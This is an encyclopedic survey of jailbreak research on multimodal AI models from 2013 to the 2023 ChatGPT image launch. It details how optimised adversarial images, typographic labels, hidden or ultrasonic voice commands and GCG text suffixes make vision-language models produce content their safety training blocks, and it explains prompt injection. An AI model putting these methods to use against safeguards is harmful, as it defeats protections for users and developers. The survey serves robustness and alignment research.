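# Jailbreak research on multimodal AI models since 2023

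## What multimodal jailbreaks are and what was known before 2023

A multimodal jailbreak is an input containing images, audio or video that gets an AI model to produce output that its safety training was meant to prevent. The targets are multimodal models, which are language models like those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots that also accept images, audio or video. Research on these attacks began in earnest in 2023, when open models that could converse about pictures appeared. Much of the method comes from earlier work, as computer scientists had been altering pictures and sounds since 2013 to fool image classifiers and speech recognisers. The later attacks apply the same techniques to systems that do far more than label objects or transcribe speech.

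### How a language model reads an image

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the sequence of vectors to compute the probability of each possible next token. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, usually by converting the image into vectors of the same kind.

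Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out the design in a very simple form with their model LLaVA. An image encoder comes first. LLaVA uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on pictures paired with captions; it divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector of visual features for each. The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because CLIP's numbers and its own have different meanings and different lengths. A projection layer does the conversion. In LLaVA it is a single matrix **W**:

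$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the visual features and $H_v$ a sequence of "visual tokens", each as long as the vector of a word. The language model, an open chat model called Vicuna, receives the visual tokens and the user's words in one sequence. The probability of an answer $X_a$ with $L$ tokens is then

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, X_{a,<i})$$

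so the image bears on every token of the answer, along with the instruction and the tokens already written. Nothing requires a visual token to match the vector of any real word. An image can therefore present the language model with inputs that no typed sentence would produce.

Training such a model takes little compute because its two large parts already exist. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) froze both the encoder and Vicuna and trained only a projection layer between them, which took about ten hours on four graphics processors. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) still describes the three-part design as the general pattern, with a small two-layer network in place of the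 single matrix.

### Why refusals came from text

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue internet text, including text that its developer would not want it to write. Developers correct this with further training. Instruction tuning gives the model examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts it towards answers that people prefer. The same process teaches the model to refuse requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a safety reward based on a classifier, made from GPT-4 itself, that judged the model's replies to safety-related prompts. The training covered both forbidden and permitted requests so that the model would not refuse everything. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that jailbreaks still existed.

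In the open vision-language models of 2023, nearly all of this training used text, because text datasets for tuning a chatbot were easy to obtain and, as Zhu and colleagues noted, nothing equivalent existed for images and text together. Liu and colleagues had to generate their 158,000 examples. They gave a text-only GPT-4 the captions of photographs and the coordinates of the objects in them, and had it write conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions as if it could see the pictures. Refusing harmful requests was not one of the three categories. In MiniGPT-4, the language model's weights did not change after Vicuna's own tuning, so any refusal it gave to a question about a picture came from training on text.

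It was hard to predict whether refusals learned from text would carry over to images. Visual tokens enter the same network as words, which is a reason to expect a model to refuse a harmful request in either form. But the refusal training had covered only the inputs that typed text produces. Outsiders could not tell how much of GPT-4's safety training involved images, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the architecture, training method and dataset construction.

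### The terms

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) traces the word "jailbreak" to the practice of exploiting flaws in an iPhone's software to install programs that Apple had not authorised. A user jailbreaks a language model by getting round the restrictions placed on it. As a harmless example, a developer trains a chatbot not to swear, but a user gets it to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate.

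In prompt injection, unlike jailbreaking, the attacker is a third party and the victim is the user. The attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for an honest user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page whose owner has included a line telling any AI to finish with a limerick. If the summary ends in a limerick, the injection has worked. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* and note that a user who jailbreaks a chatbot has no need to hide the attempt, while a third party may have to keep the planted material inconspicuous.

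An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model fail, often through changes that a person barely notices. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may label it an ostrich after faint changes to the pixels. An optimised image applies this idea to a vision-language model. The attacker computes the pixels to produce a chosen behaviour, such as making the model start its description of a landscape photograph with the word "banana". This calculation usually uses the model's gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel to make the chosen output more probable. In a typographic attack, the attacker puts readable words in the picture, which requires no calculation. For example, a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple leads a model to report an iPod.

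The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the technique. Computing the banana picture requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access, like anyone using a commercial chatbot, can only send inputs and look at outputs. That attacker can compute the picture on an open model and try it on the closed one. If the closed model also outputs "banana", the attack has transferred.

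Researchers summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that they judge to have produced the forbidden output. They judge this in different ways, so equal rates from two studies may describe quite different behaviour. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word anywhere, whereas Qi and colleagues, in their main example, sampled a hundred outputs for each instruction and inspected them by hand.

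### Two ways to build a voice assistant

Voice products differ in whether their language model receives sound directly. A pipeline voice system transcribes the user's speech, passes the text to a language model and reads the answer aloud. If a user sighs "great, more rain", the language model receives the words but not the sigh. An end-to-end voice model is one network that takes in and produces sound directly, so tone, accent and background noise can all affect its answer. A basic audio-language model falls between the two, since it takes in sound directly but may answer only in text.

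In a pipeline, doctored audio can change the words the recogniser transcribes, but the language model treats those words like typed ones. The refusals it learned from text still apply, as does any filter the developer has put on the transcript. An end-to-end model responds to the sound itself, including properties that a transcript leaves out, so an attacker can try to exploit those too. The developer can produce a transcript for checking, but the model's input doesn't have to pass through it.

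### Altered images, 2013 to 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

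The smallest change that makes a neural network assign a chosen wrong label is too hard to compute exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's error with respect to that label. The resulting changes were hard to see, but they made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a randomly chosen set of photographs "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of the classifications correct, while the much smaller computed changes left none.

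The examples also transferred between classifiers, though unevenly. Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered to fool one classifier on others, and error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. Between networks with hidden layers, the rates ranged from 2% to about 20%.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation based on linear models. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. A colour picture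 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. With an illustrative $m$ of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record in the paper's setup, the output rises by more than 10.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and their attack took a single gradient step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

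where $J$ is the model's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way. Training on such examples brought the figure down to 17.9%, but when the retrained network was wrong it was still confident, at 81.4% on average. That was a partial defence against one known attack. Nearly ten years on, Qi and colleagues still described defence against adversarial images as an open problem.

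### Commands that people could not hear, 2016 to 2018

Research on audio attacks began with phones. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues distorted spoken commands to remove cues that human listeners rely on while keeping the features that speech recognisers use. They played the results through loudspeakers to two smartphones about three metres away, with background noise in the room, and paid online workers to transcribe the same recordings. The attack was black-box, meaning that the team knew nothing about the inner workings of Google's recogniser.

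| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The percentages give the share of commands understood. The phones understood the garbled version of "OK Google" slightly more often than the normal one, but most people could not understand it at all. People understood the garbled emergency call command more often than the phones did, so the method's success depended on the phrase. With white-box access to a recogniser, the team could produce commands that people did not understand at all.

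*DolphinAttack* (2017) used ultrasonic commands, which people cannot hear. The devices' microphone circuits turned these commands into signals that the recognisers accepted. The attack worked on seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, and the demonstrations included starting a FaceTime call on an iPhone and manipulating an Audi's navigation system.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied the method used to alter photographs to speech. They computed a faint sound that, when added to a recording, made DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, transcribe any phrase they chose. They tested 100 recordings with ten wrong transcriptions for each, and DeepSpeech produced the chosen text letter for letter every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. The method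 could also make DeepSpeech transcribe a sentence from a clip of classical music. But the attack was white-box, and they fed the altered files directly into the recogniser, whereas the commands of 2016 had still worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

All of these attacks gave a machine words that it then acted on. None had to overcome a refusal, because the assistants of the time did little more than carry out commands.

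### Written labels and CLIP, 2021

The typographic attack came out of a study of CLIP, the network that would later serve as LLaVA's image encoder. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that it was learning to read. This ability made CLIP vulnerable. The team found a unit inside it that responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that dollar signs on a photograph of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank. Handwriting worked too, so anyone with a pen could mount the attack. The example of the apple classified as an iPod comes from this research, as the technology news site The Decoder reported at the time.

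Models built on CLIP inherited the problem to some degree. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, photographed hundreds of kinds of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them, then had models choose between the object and the word. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% accuracy with the notes blanked out to 40% with the words showing. A LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, which uses a CLIP encoder, fell from 99% to 58%. A larger LLaVA with the same encoder still scored 85%, which suggests that a stronger language model can make up for many of the encoder's errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost less than three percentage points. A model that resists these mistakes about what a picture shows may still follow a harmful request written in an image.

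### Spring 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images and text, but released only text input. Image input remained a research preview, which OpenAI was preparing with a single partner, Be My Eyes, a Danish startup whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Be My Eyes was using it to build a "virtual volunteer". Independent researchers could not send GPT-4 images or inspect its weights.

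MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA followed in April. Zhu and colleagues built MiniGPT-4 to test their guess that GPT-4's skill with pictures came mainly from a stronger language model. On 100 requests, such as writing a recipe from a photograph of a dish or explaining a meme, MiniGPT-4 satisfied human judges 65 times and BLIP-2, an earlier model, five times. The MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA teams both published their code and trained models, so anyone with suitable hardware could trace a chosen answer back through the language model, projection layer and encoder to the pixels. By June, two groups had used this access to compute images that jailbroke the open models.

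## The June 2023 papers that jailbroke open models with optimised images

In June 2023, two research groups posted papers days apart on attacking open vision-language models with optimised images. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) computed a single image that made MiniGPT-4 comply with many kinds of harmful request. On 26 June, Carlini and colleagues compared text and image attacks and found that the image attacks worked every time, while the text attacks of the time mostly failed. Both groups had white-box access to the models.

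Qi and colleagues revised their paper in August, adding two more models and putting the word "aligned" in the title. Their figures below come from that version.

### An image computed from 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, which turns each picture into 32 visual tokens. They wanted a universal attack, one image that a user could pair with any harmful request. To optimise the image, they needed examples of text that the model should never write. They got these by prompting LLaMA-1, an early open model from Meta that had no safety training, and sorting the output by hand. The final list had 66 derogatory sentences, of which 21 were about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity as a whole.

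The attack looks for the picture that makes these sentences most probable:

$$x' = \underset{\hat{x}\,:\;\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p\left(y_i \mid \hat{x}, \varnothing\right)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary starting picture, $\hat{x}$ is a candidate picture, $y_i$ is one of the sentences, and $p$ is the probability that the model writes that sentence when given the candidate. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the user's text is left empty. The negative logarithm turns high probabilities into small numbers. A sentence with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the picture with the smallest sum makes the whole list most likely.

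The condition under "arg min" limits how much the image can change. With $\varepsilon$ at 16/255, each colour value can change by at most 16 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale, and the result still looks like the original picture. Qi and colleagues also tried limits of 32 and 64 levels, and no limit. A jailbreak image doesn't need to look unaltered, so the tight limits mainly show how small a change is enough.

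They found the picture with projected gradient descent, which repeats many times the kind of gradient step that Goodfellow and colleagues took once. Each round feeds the current picture to the model and adds up how improbable a batch of the sentences is as output. It then uses the gradient to move every colour value a small step in the direction that should reduce this total. The "projection" step enforces the budget and is unrelated to the projection layer inside the model. A value that started at 100 with a budget of 16 must stay between 84 and 116, so if a step takes it to 117, the method puts it back to 116. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds, which a single graphics processor could handle.

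### Why one image worked for other requests

The optimised image also made MiniGPT-4 more likely to write disinformation or help with violent crime when a user asked for it in text, even though the optimisation included no user requests and its 66 sentences covered a narrow range of topics.

Qi and colleagues explained this by analogy with prompt tuning, in which researchers keep a model's weights fixed and compute input vectors that make it perform some task. A small set of examples can be enough, because the vectors only have to bring out behaviour that the model learned in pretraining. An image that raises the probability of 66 hateful sentences may do so by making the model generally hostile and compliant, which then affects its answers to other requests. Similarly, vectors tuned on a few dozen lines of pirate talk would probably make a chatbot discuss income tax like a pirate.

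Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins its answer with something harmful tends to continue that way, so an attacker's image only has to make the first few words harmful.

The analogy was an interpretation that the jailbreak results alone could not confirm. In September 2023, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) gave better evidence in *Image Hijacks* that a picture can act as an instruction. They wrote an instruction telling LLaVA that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome, and recorded the model's token probabilities on a large set of ordinary prompts with that instruction included. Then they computed an image that produced nearly the same probabilities without the instruction. When there was no limit on how much the pixels could change, the image led to answers consistent with Rome on 85% of 20 test questions, compared with none for an ordinary image. When asked which river runs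 beside the tower, for example, the model named the Tiber. The rate was only 10% when each pixel value could change by at most 16 levels.

### How often MiniGPT-4 complied

Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each and judged every answer by hand. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the requested harmful content.

| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
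|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimised image, budget 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimised image, budget 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimised image, budget 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

Every optimised image raised MiniGPT-4's compliance rate in every category. But the model's safeguards were already weak, since with an ordinary picture it complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or help with violence. The categories were also small. All the figures in the last column are multiples of one in thirty, which suggests that they come from three instructions with ten answers each. The apparent drop between the 32-level and 64-level budgets may therefore be due to chance.

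Qi and colleagues also ran an automatic test on a larger set of prompts, using 1,225 text openings that tend to lead language models into toxic continuations (the "challenging" subset of the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark). Two toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, scored the output on six attributes, such as threats and profanity. With an ordinary image, Perspective scored 34.8% of continuations as toxic on at least one attribute. The optimised images raised this to between 53.6% and 67.2%. Detoxify gave lower figures but a similar rise, from 29.1% to as much as 61.4%. On Perspective's scoring, the share of continuations that attacked an identity group rose more than sixfold, as one would expect from the contents of the 66 sentences.

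The result also held for a model with stronger safety training. Qi and colleagues built a version of LLaVA around LLaMA-2-Chat, a Meta model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and kept the language model's weights frozen to preserve its refusals. The share of toxic continuations rose from 9.2% with an ordinary image to 52.3% with the best optimised image.

Qi and colleagues tested one defence, DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming picture and then uses an image generator to clean it up. This is meant to destroy the computed pattern. For the 64-level image, it cut toxicity from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise, which is about the level of an ordinary picture. The 16-level image, which had been changed least, was harder to clean, and toxicity stayed between 37.5% and 49.8%. Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about the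 defence might design around it. It also can't stop people who run an open model on their own machines, because they can leave the defence out.

### From one open model to another

The August revision tested whether an image computed on one model worked on another. The third model was InstructBLIP, which, like MiniGPT-4, uses a frozen Vicuna as its language model. The table shows the percentage of continuations on the same benchmark that Perspective scored as toxic.

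| Image computed on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA with LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Transfer was less steady than it looks here, and less steady than Qi and colleagues described it. Each attack figure is the highest of four, one for each budget, and the paper's appendix gives the full results. In seven of the 24 tests across models, the optimised image left the target slightly less toxic than no attack did. For example, the images computed on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP without a limit lowered LLaVA's rate from 9.2% to about 6.5%. Transfer was dependable only from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, which share a language model and have similar encoders. All four images pushed toxicity above 50% there. Someone attacking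 an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which of the four images to use.

Bailey and colleagues found no transfer under a stricter test, in which an image had to make the model output one exact sentence. Images computed on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, or vice versa. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still 0% on BLIP-2, although it made the target sentence somewhat more probable there. The two sets of results are compatible, because a small effect on a model that is already toxic a third of the time can raise its toxicity score by ten points, but the stricter test counts only an exact match.

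### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A footnote by Qi and colleagues compares the number of pictures an attacker can choose from with the number of texts. MiniGPT-4 takes pictures 224 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value. The number of possible pictures is

$$256^{\,3 \times 224 \times 224} = 256^{\,150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

Each of these pictures takes up 32 tokens in the model's input. For a text of the same length, with a dictionary of 10,000 words, the number is

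$$\left(10^4\right)^{32} = 10^{128}$$

Neither the choice of dictionary nor the limit on pixel changes makes much difference. Vicuna's own vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give about $10^{144}$ texts. Limiting pixel changes to 16 levels leaves each colour value up to 33 options, which allows as many as $10^{228{,}579}$ pictures.

The attacker's main advantage with images is that pixel values are nearly continuous. Raising one value by one level changes the probability of a target sentence slightly, roughly as the gradient predicts, and thousands of such small gains add up. With text, an attacker can replace "cat" with "dog" but cannot move a tenth of the way there, and the gradient at "cat" is a poor guide to what the model will do with "dog". The larger space of possible images might also contain more solutions, but size alone doesn't make one easy to find, since even $10^{128}$ texts are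 too many to try one by one.

Qi and colleagues checked this by running a text attack with the same 66 sentences as its target. They allowed it 32 tokens, did not require the text to make sense and gave it about 12 times as much computation as the image attack. The text attack still ended with a larger sum than even the image with the 16-level budget. In the table of hand-judged answers, the optimised text jailbroke MiniGPT-4 to some extent, but it cut compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50.1% to 24.0%. Qi and colleagues did not claim that text attacks are inherently weaker. They had no theoretical guarantee of it, and noted that better methods for searching over tokens might narrow the gap.

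### Text attacks that missed known answers

Carlini and colleagues looked into that possibility directly. When a text attack on an aligned model fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may just not have found an input that works, and the result looks the same either way.

They first tested two existing white-box methods, ARCA and GBDA, under a realistic restriction. A chatbot application adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn, so the attacker never controls the last tokens before the answer. Some earlier research had allowed that control. With 30 tokens to place at the end of the user's message, ARCA got toxic output from the older GPT-2 in 84% of cases, from LLaMA in 61%, and from Vicuna, the only one of the three tuned to refuse, in 8%. GBDA's rates were 16%, 10% and 1%.

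On these numbers, Vicuna's safety training seemed to work. To check this, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that were certain to have a solution. GPT-2 nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if the preceding words are "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely instead. For many prompts like "Barack", the team used brute force to try huge numbers of preceding texts, sampling up to a million when there were too many to cover, and noted the rare continuations. They then tested whether each attack could find any preceding text that made the model produce a given rare continuation. Brute force had already found one such text, so any failure had to come from the attack itself.

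ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks' failures against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. The brute-force search took too much computation to repeat on larger models, so all these cases used GPT-2. The team argued that attacks too weak for GPT-2 were unlikely to do better on aligned models, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

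### Images that worked every time

Carlini and colleagues also used projected gradient descent for their image attacks, but with a narrower aim than Qi and colleagues. For a given conversation, they started from an image of random noise and changed it until the model began its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They tested the attack on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter (another open vision-language model) and two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of which had a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on all four models.

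The success rate didn't distinguish between the models, so the team also reported how much each picture had changed from its starting point, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

| Model | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4, language model tuned with human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| MiniGPT-4, language model tuned on instructions | 100% | 2.51 |
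| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

LLaVA could be jailbroken with much smaller image changes than the other models. Carlini and colleagues called it ten times more vulnerable, but their published averages differ by a factor of about three to four and a half. They did not identify which part of LLaVA's design was responsible. Training with human feedback made almost no difference to the distortion needed for MiniGPT-4, and the small gap between its two versions is well within the variation from one image to the next.

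### The conjecture and the text attack of July 2023

Carlini and colleagues conjectured from these two results that a better text attack might also get harmful output from aligned language models. Their image attacks had shown that some input vectors make such a model misbehave, and their test cases had shown that existing text attacks miss solutions known to exist. The results did not prove the conjecture, because typed text might be unable to produce any of the harmful vectors.

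Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) settled the matter a month later in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), computes a string of tokens to add to the end of a user's request. The string is meant to make the model begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request, as in "Sure, here is" followed by the thing asked for. If the target were only the word "Sure", the attack might settle on a suffix that amounts to "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which the model could agree to without answering the original request.

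In each round, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacement tokens for every position in the string. It then tests a random selection of these single-token swaps on the model and keeps the best. GCG uses gradients only as a rough filter because they poorly predict the effect of replacing one token with another. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically, but considered replacements at only one position per round, chosen in advance.

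That small difference had a large effect when the task was to make the model output an exact harmful string. On a Vicuna model with seven billion parameters, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings, AutoPrompt for 25% and GBDA for none. On LLaMA-2-Chat, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%. For harmful requests, each method computed a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. Both suffixes worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna, while on LLaMA-2-Chat GCG's worked on 84% and AutoPrompt's on 35%. Much of the improvement on harmful requests for a lightly defended model like Vicuna therefore seems to have come from choosing a better target, and an older search method was good enough.

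Little of Zou and colleagues' method was new, so they wondered why nobody had managed this before. They guessed that it was because earlier research had mostly tried to fool text classifiers. Those attacks count only if the altered text keeps its meaning, which rules out the kind of gibberish that can get a chatbot to answer harmful requests.

Some of the suffixes transferred to closed chatbots. The team counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, and reported success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2. They suspected that the rate for GPT-3.5 was high partly because they had computed the suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Experiments with optimised images on closed products came later.

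The conjecture was right, but image attacks still had some advantage over text attacks. Bailey and colleagues ran GCG and their own image attack against the same LLaVA model, built on LLaMA-2-Chat, and judged the answers to 100 new harmful requests by hand. The model complied with 4% of the requests when shown an ordinary picture, 82% with the GCG text and 92% with the best optimised images. Removing the limit on the pixels lowered the rate to 64%, apparently because the model produced the agreeable opening perfectly but then failed to answer the question. The gap between images and text was much wider when the attacker needed the model to output one exact sentence, which an image could achieve every time and GCG achieved in 13.5% of cases.

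GCG's output also looks like nonsense, a weakness that a picture can avoid. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences easily detect such suffixes and that attacks of this kind have had limited practical impact. They try to produce readable text instead.

### What the June results were worth

The attacks of June 2023 required access to a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that every open aligned model of the time was a fine-tuned version of an open model with no safety training, so anyone who wanted harmful text could more easily use that original model than attack the aligned one. For this reason, they expected their paper to cause little short-term harm.

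Qi and colleagues saw more practical risk. Companies were building products on open models, so an attacker could compute an image using the public weights and then use it against a product. A skilled attacker could also post the image online for others to use without knowing how it worked. Both points are fair for products that run the same model the image was computed on. For other products, they depend on the image also working on a different model, and the evidence for that was patchy.

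The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, which limited the harm they could do once jailbroken. In one of Carlini and colleagues' examples, MiniGPT-4 refused to explain how to get away with killing a neighbour, then complied when it was given an optimised image. It advised looking at a map and having a backup plan. The team called this "rather poor advice" and blamed the model's lack of competence. They added that a better model might give more dangerous answers, which was a reasonable worry, though the experiment could not show that it was true.

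The 100% success rate also needs some care. Carlini and colleagues' word check counted one answer in their text experiments as a success although Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help. The team found fewer than ten such cases, so the rule probably didn't distort the totals much. But when an attacker optimises an image until the model says a chosen rude phrase, success shows that the image controls the output, not that the model will help with something dangerous. The hand-judged tests of Qi and colleagues come closer to measuring that, but their model refused too little even before the attack. Three months later, Bailey and colleagues gave the best answer to both objections, using a model that complied with 4% of harmful requests before the attack and 92% after it, as judged by people.

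### Adversarial examples as an alignment problem

Both groups presented their results as a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Earlier research on adversarial examples had mostly studied classifiers that mislabel pictures, while alignment research had mostly tested models with prompts that people wrote. Carlini and colleagues asked whether aligned models were also "adversarially aligned", meaning that they stay harmless even when someone computes the worst possible input. They noted that some alignment researchers regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. If those researchers are right, a model that behaves well on almost every input isn't safe enough, because a single successful attack could be devastating. The team therefore cared less about any particular attacker than about how badly a model could behave. They compared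 the work to cryptography, where designing a secure cipher requires understanding how people break ciphers.

Qi and colleagues asked, "how can we achieve AI alignment without addressing adversarial examples in an adversarial environment?" Image classifiers still had no reliable defence against such examples, and chatbots are harder to protect because their answers don't come from a fixed list of labels and there is no clear definition of a wrong one. The best-known defences are also designed for tiny changes to a picture, but a jailbreak can use larger ones.

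In July 2023 Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, suggested that the EU's AI Act could promote and standardise methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Qi and colleagues replied that their image had jailbroken a model trained with that method, and that safety training on text does not protect a model's other inputs "for free". They wanted any rules to leave room for new methods as models gained new kinds of input. OpenAI cited their paper in September 2023, when it launched image input in ChatGPT.

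## The launch of image input in ChatGPT, September 2023

OpenAI began rolling out image input to ChatGPT's paying users on 25 September 2023. In its launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), the company suggested photographing the contents of a fridge to get ideas for dinner. The same update added spoken conversation through a pipeline voice system, in which OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the user's words. People who wanted to jailbreak a model with pictures now had a far more capable target than MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA, though only black-box access to it.

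On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the risks, tests and safeguards for GPT-4V, or GPT-4 with image input. The card describes two tests of multimodal jailbreaks and an added check on words that appear in images. Neither the tests nor the check covered prompt injections, which made up most of the tricks that users published in October.

### Preparation for the launch

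OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and gave Be My Eyes early access in March 2023. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part in the first trial. By September, 16,000 users were together requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI also gave access to more than a thousand other testers. It sampled their requests from July and August to see how often they asked the model to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Outside experts searched for failures by hand, a practice called red teaming.

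ChatGPT's image input ran on multimodal versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to OpenAI's announcement. The card covers only GPT-4V.

### Known jailbreaks turned into screenshots

Many text jailbreaks wrap a forbidden request in convoluted reasoning meant to make the model ignore its training. A developer can search typed messages for known jailbreak wording, but this search finds nothing if the user sends the words as an image. OpenAI acknowledged that the defence then has to rely on the model's ability to understand the image.

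OpenAI tested whether image input let users bypass the model's existing safeguards. It turned a set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots and measured how often the model refused, since the model might comply with a screenshot of a jailbreak that it would refuse as typed text.

OpenAI reported that refusals on screenshots reached 100%, its internal target. It credited this to the model's training combined with a separate "refusal system" around the model. The combined figure is the relevant one for ChatGPT's users, who faced both layers, but it doesn't show how often the model would have refused by itself.

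It is also unclear what the screenshots contained. OpenAI said the test used known jailbreaks, but labelled the result as coming from screenshots of "a text refusal dataset", which could mean plain forbidden requests. Those are easier to refuse than jailbreaks. A model might turn down a direct request for a forged doctor's note but write one as part of an elaborate story. In either case, the test used text written for text-only models. OpenAI noted that attackers could also put "visual reasoning cues" in pictures, which screenshots of typed words don't test. Academic attacks designed for pictures, such as FigStep, followed that autumn.

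The card suggests that refusal training on text alone was not enough for images. GPT-4V refused forbidden typed requests as well as its base language model did, but OpenAI needed both additional training examples with images and the refusal system to reach its target on screenshots.

### Harmful words replaced by pictures

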